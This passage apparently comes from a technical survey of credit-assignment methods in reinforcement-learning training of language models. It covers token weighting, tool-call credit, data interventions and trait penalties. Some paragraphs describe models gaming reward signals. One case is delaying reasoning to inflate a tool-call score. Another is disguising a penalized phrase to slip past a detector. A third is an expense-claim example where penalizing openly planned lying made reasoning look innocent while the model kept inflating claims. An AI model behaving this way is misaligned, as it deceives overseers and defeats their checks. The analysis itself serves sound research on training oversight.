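Zhang also says that a comparison measures a causal effect only if both branches start from the same state and then use the same policy and grader. For an agent, that state includes files, web pages and other parts of its environment that its text doesn't record. Critics, judges and probability scores only predict credit until someone checks them against such a comparison.

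A log alone may not show even whether a choice helps or hurts. Suppose an agent's choice always copies a hidden coin flip, and every logged attempt succeeds. Forcing one choice rather than the other could raise the success rate by 50 points or lower it by 50, and the log would be the same either way.

**Sensitivity weights.** He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, propose CSCR, which rescores a finished response under two extra prompts. One praises the solution extravagantly and the other condemns it. A token's sensitivity $s$ is the larger of the two changes in its log-probability, ignoring sign, and its weight is

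$$w=\begin{cases}1,&s<0.05\\[2pt]1-0.2\,\big(1-e^{-10(s-0.05)}\big),&s\ge0.05.\end{cases}$$

CSCR reduces the credit of the most sensitive tokens by at most a fifth, then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within the response. The most sensitive tokens are mostly words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and operators are barely sensitive.

CSCR raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 49.0% to 53.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 71.2% to 73.3% with the 4-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed when the maximum reduction was set to 50% or 100% instead of 20%.

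The method measures how a token responds to reward and penalty. It doesn't measure the token's effect on the answer, because it never changes the token and reruns the response. It therefore can't tell whether "Wait" is replaceable or starts a correction that the solution depends on. Giving the sensitive tokens up to 20% more credit also beat GRPO, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they should get less.

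Weights that depend on the sampled token also break the proof that a baseline adds no bias. Take the phrase that appears 80% of the time after factoring, where the average multiplier is +0.4. If its own tokens lose 20% of their credit and omitting it loses none, the average push becomes

$$0.8\times0.4\times0.2\times0.8-0.2\times0.4\times0.8=-0.013$$

instead of zero. After listing, where the average multiplier is −0.4 and the phrase is rare, the push is +0.013. CSCR would make the phrase slightly rarer after the good method and slightly more common after the bad one, for no reason connected with success.

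Models often state an answer, keep reasoning and then change the answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes DASH, a method that uses these intermediate answers as checkpoints to assign credit to segments of a response. If a model correctly finds that 360 has 24 divisors but then changes its answer to 20, the reasoning that led away from 24 gets a negative advantage, and the reasoning before it gets a small positive one. The wrong response also receives partial credit in the reward, and this credit is larger when less text follows the change.

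On a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, DASH raised the average on four benchmarks from 57.0% to 57.5% when added to GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to Dr. GRPO. The gain on Phi-4-reasoning-plus was larger, at 4.1 points. But without the partial credit, the Nemotron average with GRPO fell to 54.6%, below both plain GRPO and the untrained model. The segment advantages therefore did not help on their own, and the changed reward may explain much of the improvement.

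DASH does no resampling and gives every phrase in a segment that ends at the right answer the same positive multiplier, whether or not the phrase contributed. Credit therefore still reflects correlation with the right answer, but over part of a response instead of the whole. The partial credit also creates some incentive to mention several plausible answers along the way.

**Tool-call credit.** TACO comes closer to an intervention. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, trained a vision model that writes code to crop or zoom an image. They interrupt it just before the code runs and make it answer at once, then make it answer again after it has seen and considered the result. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the call's value is

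$$\Delta=r(\text{answer after})-r(\text{answer before}).$$

If the call turned a right answer into a wrong one, the final answer's negative advantage falls only on the code and the reasoning after it. If the answer was right both before and after the call, the method withholds the final answer's advantage from the code and later reasoning. That rule would apply to the needless web searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment. But the method doesn't discourage such calls if every call in the group was equally redundant, because all the values of $\Delta$ are then zero.

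TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve image benchmarks, while the best earlier tool-using model in the comparison averaged 63.7%. The models were trained differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the new credit assignment.

Feng and colleagues point out that a model could raise the score of a single forced answer by writing its conclusion early. Taking the difference between the scores of answers forced before and after the tool call cancels that gain, because an early conclusion improves both answers. But a model can still increase the difference by delaying its reasoning until after the call, so that the first answer is wrong. The difference also compares using the tool with stopping immediately, so a call can look useful merely because more thinking followed it. Letting the model continue without the tool would be a fairer test.

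### Changing the data

No credit-assignment method, however exact, will stop reinforcing a phrase that the model needs. The gap between the model's success rates with and without the phrase can change, but closing it requires practice without the phrase.

That practice becomes scarce as the habit grows. Once the phrase appears in 90% of responses, only 10% teach the model to choose a method without it. A developer can block the phrase in half the training responses at the point where it would appear, and let the model continue from there. This gives the model five times as much practice without the phrase. As the model learns to factor both with and without the phrase, the gap closes and the phrase stops earning credit.

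After the edit, the model should write the rest of the response itself. Deleting the phrase from a finished response and keeping the rest would train the model on text it might never have produced. The update should also skip the forced tokens, since the model did not choose them.

*InT* (2026) applies a related idea to wrong responses. The model proposes its own interventions, targeting the step where the solution went wrong. Training can then use groups in which every response failed, even though the group-relative advantage there is zero.

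When the feature is in the prompt, the developer can vary it independently of what earns a reward. In a direct test by Soubki and colleagues, which left the reward unchanged, the model learned to follow hints only when the hints were right more often than guessing would have been. Similarly, the model in Yang and colleagues' experiment ran few extra searches in response to a meaningless cue once enough of the cued questions were mathematics problems.

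Both experiments kept a habit from forming, but neither tried to remove one the model already had. After the gap closes, the outcome reward does not make the phrase less common. Changing the data also does little for a phrase that merely accompanies a good method, because the phrase's frequency never depended on its usefulness. A phrase that shares parameters with the method will keep becoming more common as long as the model is learning the method.

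### Penalizing the trait

The remaining option is to make the trait cost something. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training on

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,z(x,y),$$

where $z$ is the trait's score and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. If responses succeed at rate $q_1$ with the trait and $q_0$ without it, the trait becomes less attractive than its absence when

$$\lambda>q_1-q_0.$$

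If a phrase merely follows factoring, the gap is zero, so even a small penalty will make the phrase rarer without hurting the model's performance.

When the model depends on a phrase, a penalty of 0.2 doesn't stop the phrase at first, because the gap starts at 0.48. In the example with exact gradient steps and separate logits, the phrase's frequency rises to a little over 80% before it begins to decline. By then the model has learned to factor without the phrase, and the gap drops below 0.2. A penalty above 0.48 would reduce the phrase's frequency at once, but the success rate could fall toward 26% if the model dropped the phrase before learning to factor without it. Forcing the phrase out of some responses first makes a small penalty work sooner.

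When the phrase and the method share parameters, the penalty can slow useful learning. Suppose the phrase's logit is half the method's logit plus a parameter of its own. At the start, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.32$ stops the phrase from rising but slows learning of the method by 20%. If the two choices share one logit, a penalty can't separate them, and any $\lambda$ above 0.8 would teach the model to stop factoring.

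Group normalization can cancel out the chosen $\lambda$. Suppose all eight responses are correct and four contain the phrase. With $\lambda=0.01$, the rewards are 0.99 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.005, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.5 gives the same advantages. Without the division, the 0.01 penalty would give advantages of only ±0.005. The same cancellation happens when all eight responses are wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes it for small bonuses that reward an agent's predictions, and links it to training runs that collapsed.

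One alternative is to normalize the task reward and the added term separately and then apply the coefficient. *GDPO* (2026) did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model formatted 81% of responses correctly, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO, and its average accuracy was 32.8% instead of 30.2%. When the division by the standard deviation was dropped altogether, the model did not learn the format (0%). But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that none of four attempts at separate normalization beat the existing setup. It attributes this to the extra terms diluting the correctness signal, although one run also ran out of memory.

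*What Broke & Why* recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. *Act Wisely* (2026) does this for tool use. Its efficiency reward is 1 for no calls and 0.5 for one call, and is normalized only among correct responses, so an agent can't earn it by giving up early. If the penalty applies only to correct responses, the break-even point moves to $\lambda=1-q_0/q_1$, which is 0.65 for the phrase that the model depends on.

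Penalties on tool calls can work well when many calls are unnecessary. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a model that chose tools for questions about genomes used 2.19 tools per question when it was rewarded only for correctness and 1.19 when redundant calls were also penalized. Its best accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 49.2% without, but this difference is small and the runs had different starting points.

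Calls are easy to count correctly, but most traits need a detector that can miss them, and a model can learn to satisfy the detector while keeping the trait. If the program penalizes "Let's be careful", a response that opens with "Careful now" may get the same benefit without the penalty. It then earns $q_1$, while the original phrase earns $q_1-\lambda$ and leaving out both earns $q_0$. As long as the trait helps, the disguised version earns the most, however large the penalty is. In the expense-claim example, a penalty on openly planning to lie made the model's reasoning look innocent, but the model kept inflating the claims.

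When the reward gap is zero, a disguised phrase gets no more reward than leaving the phrase out, so training doesn't favor it. Penalties are therefore safest for traits that don't increase reward, and a developer should close the gap before penalizing a trait that does.

### From measurement to remedy

1. **Measure the trait.** Record its frequency at several checkpoints, in at least a few runs with different random seeds, and compare it with control traits that started out about as common.
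2. **Intervene on it.** Return to a checkpoint where the trait was rising quickly, because a dependence can disappear by the end of training. Force the trait in and out at the same points in many responses, and compare the success rates.
3. **Identify the situation.** Take saved text up to the points where the trait could appear, and compute the trait's probability there under an early and a late checkpoint. This needs no new samples. If the probability on the same text hasn't changed, the trait spread because the text before it changed.

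| Success changes when the trait is forced in or out | Probability after the same earlier text | Direction across runs | Likely situation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Rises or falls | Varies | Chance | Larger groups, or resampling late in the response |
| No | About the same | Rises | Follows a good choice | Leave it, or use a small penalty |
| Yes | Rises | Rises | The model depends on it | Force it out and continue, then a small penalty if needed |
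| No | Rises | Rises | Shared parameters | A moderate penalty, while tracking task success |

4. **Apply one remedy and repeat the intervention.** If the remedy is a penalty, use a second detector that played no part in the reward, and read some of the responses that the first one passed. A trait can have more than one cause, so a remedy that stops only part of the rise may still be the right one for that part.
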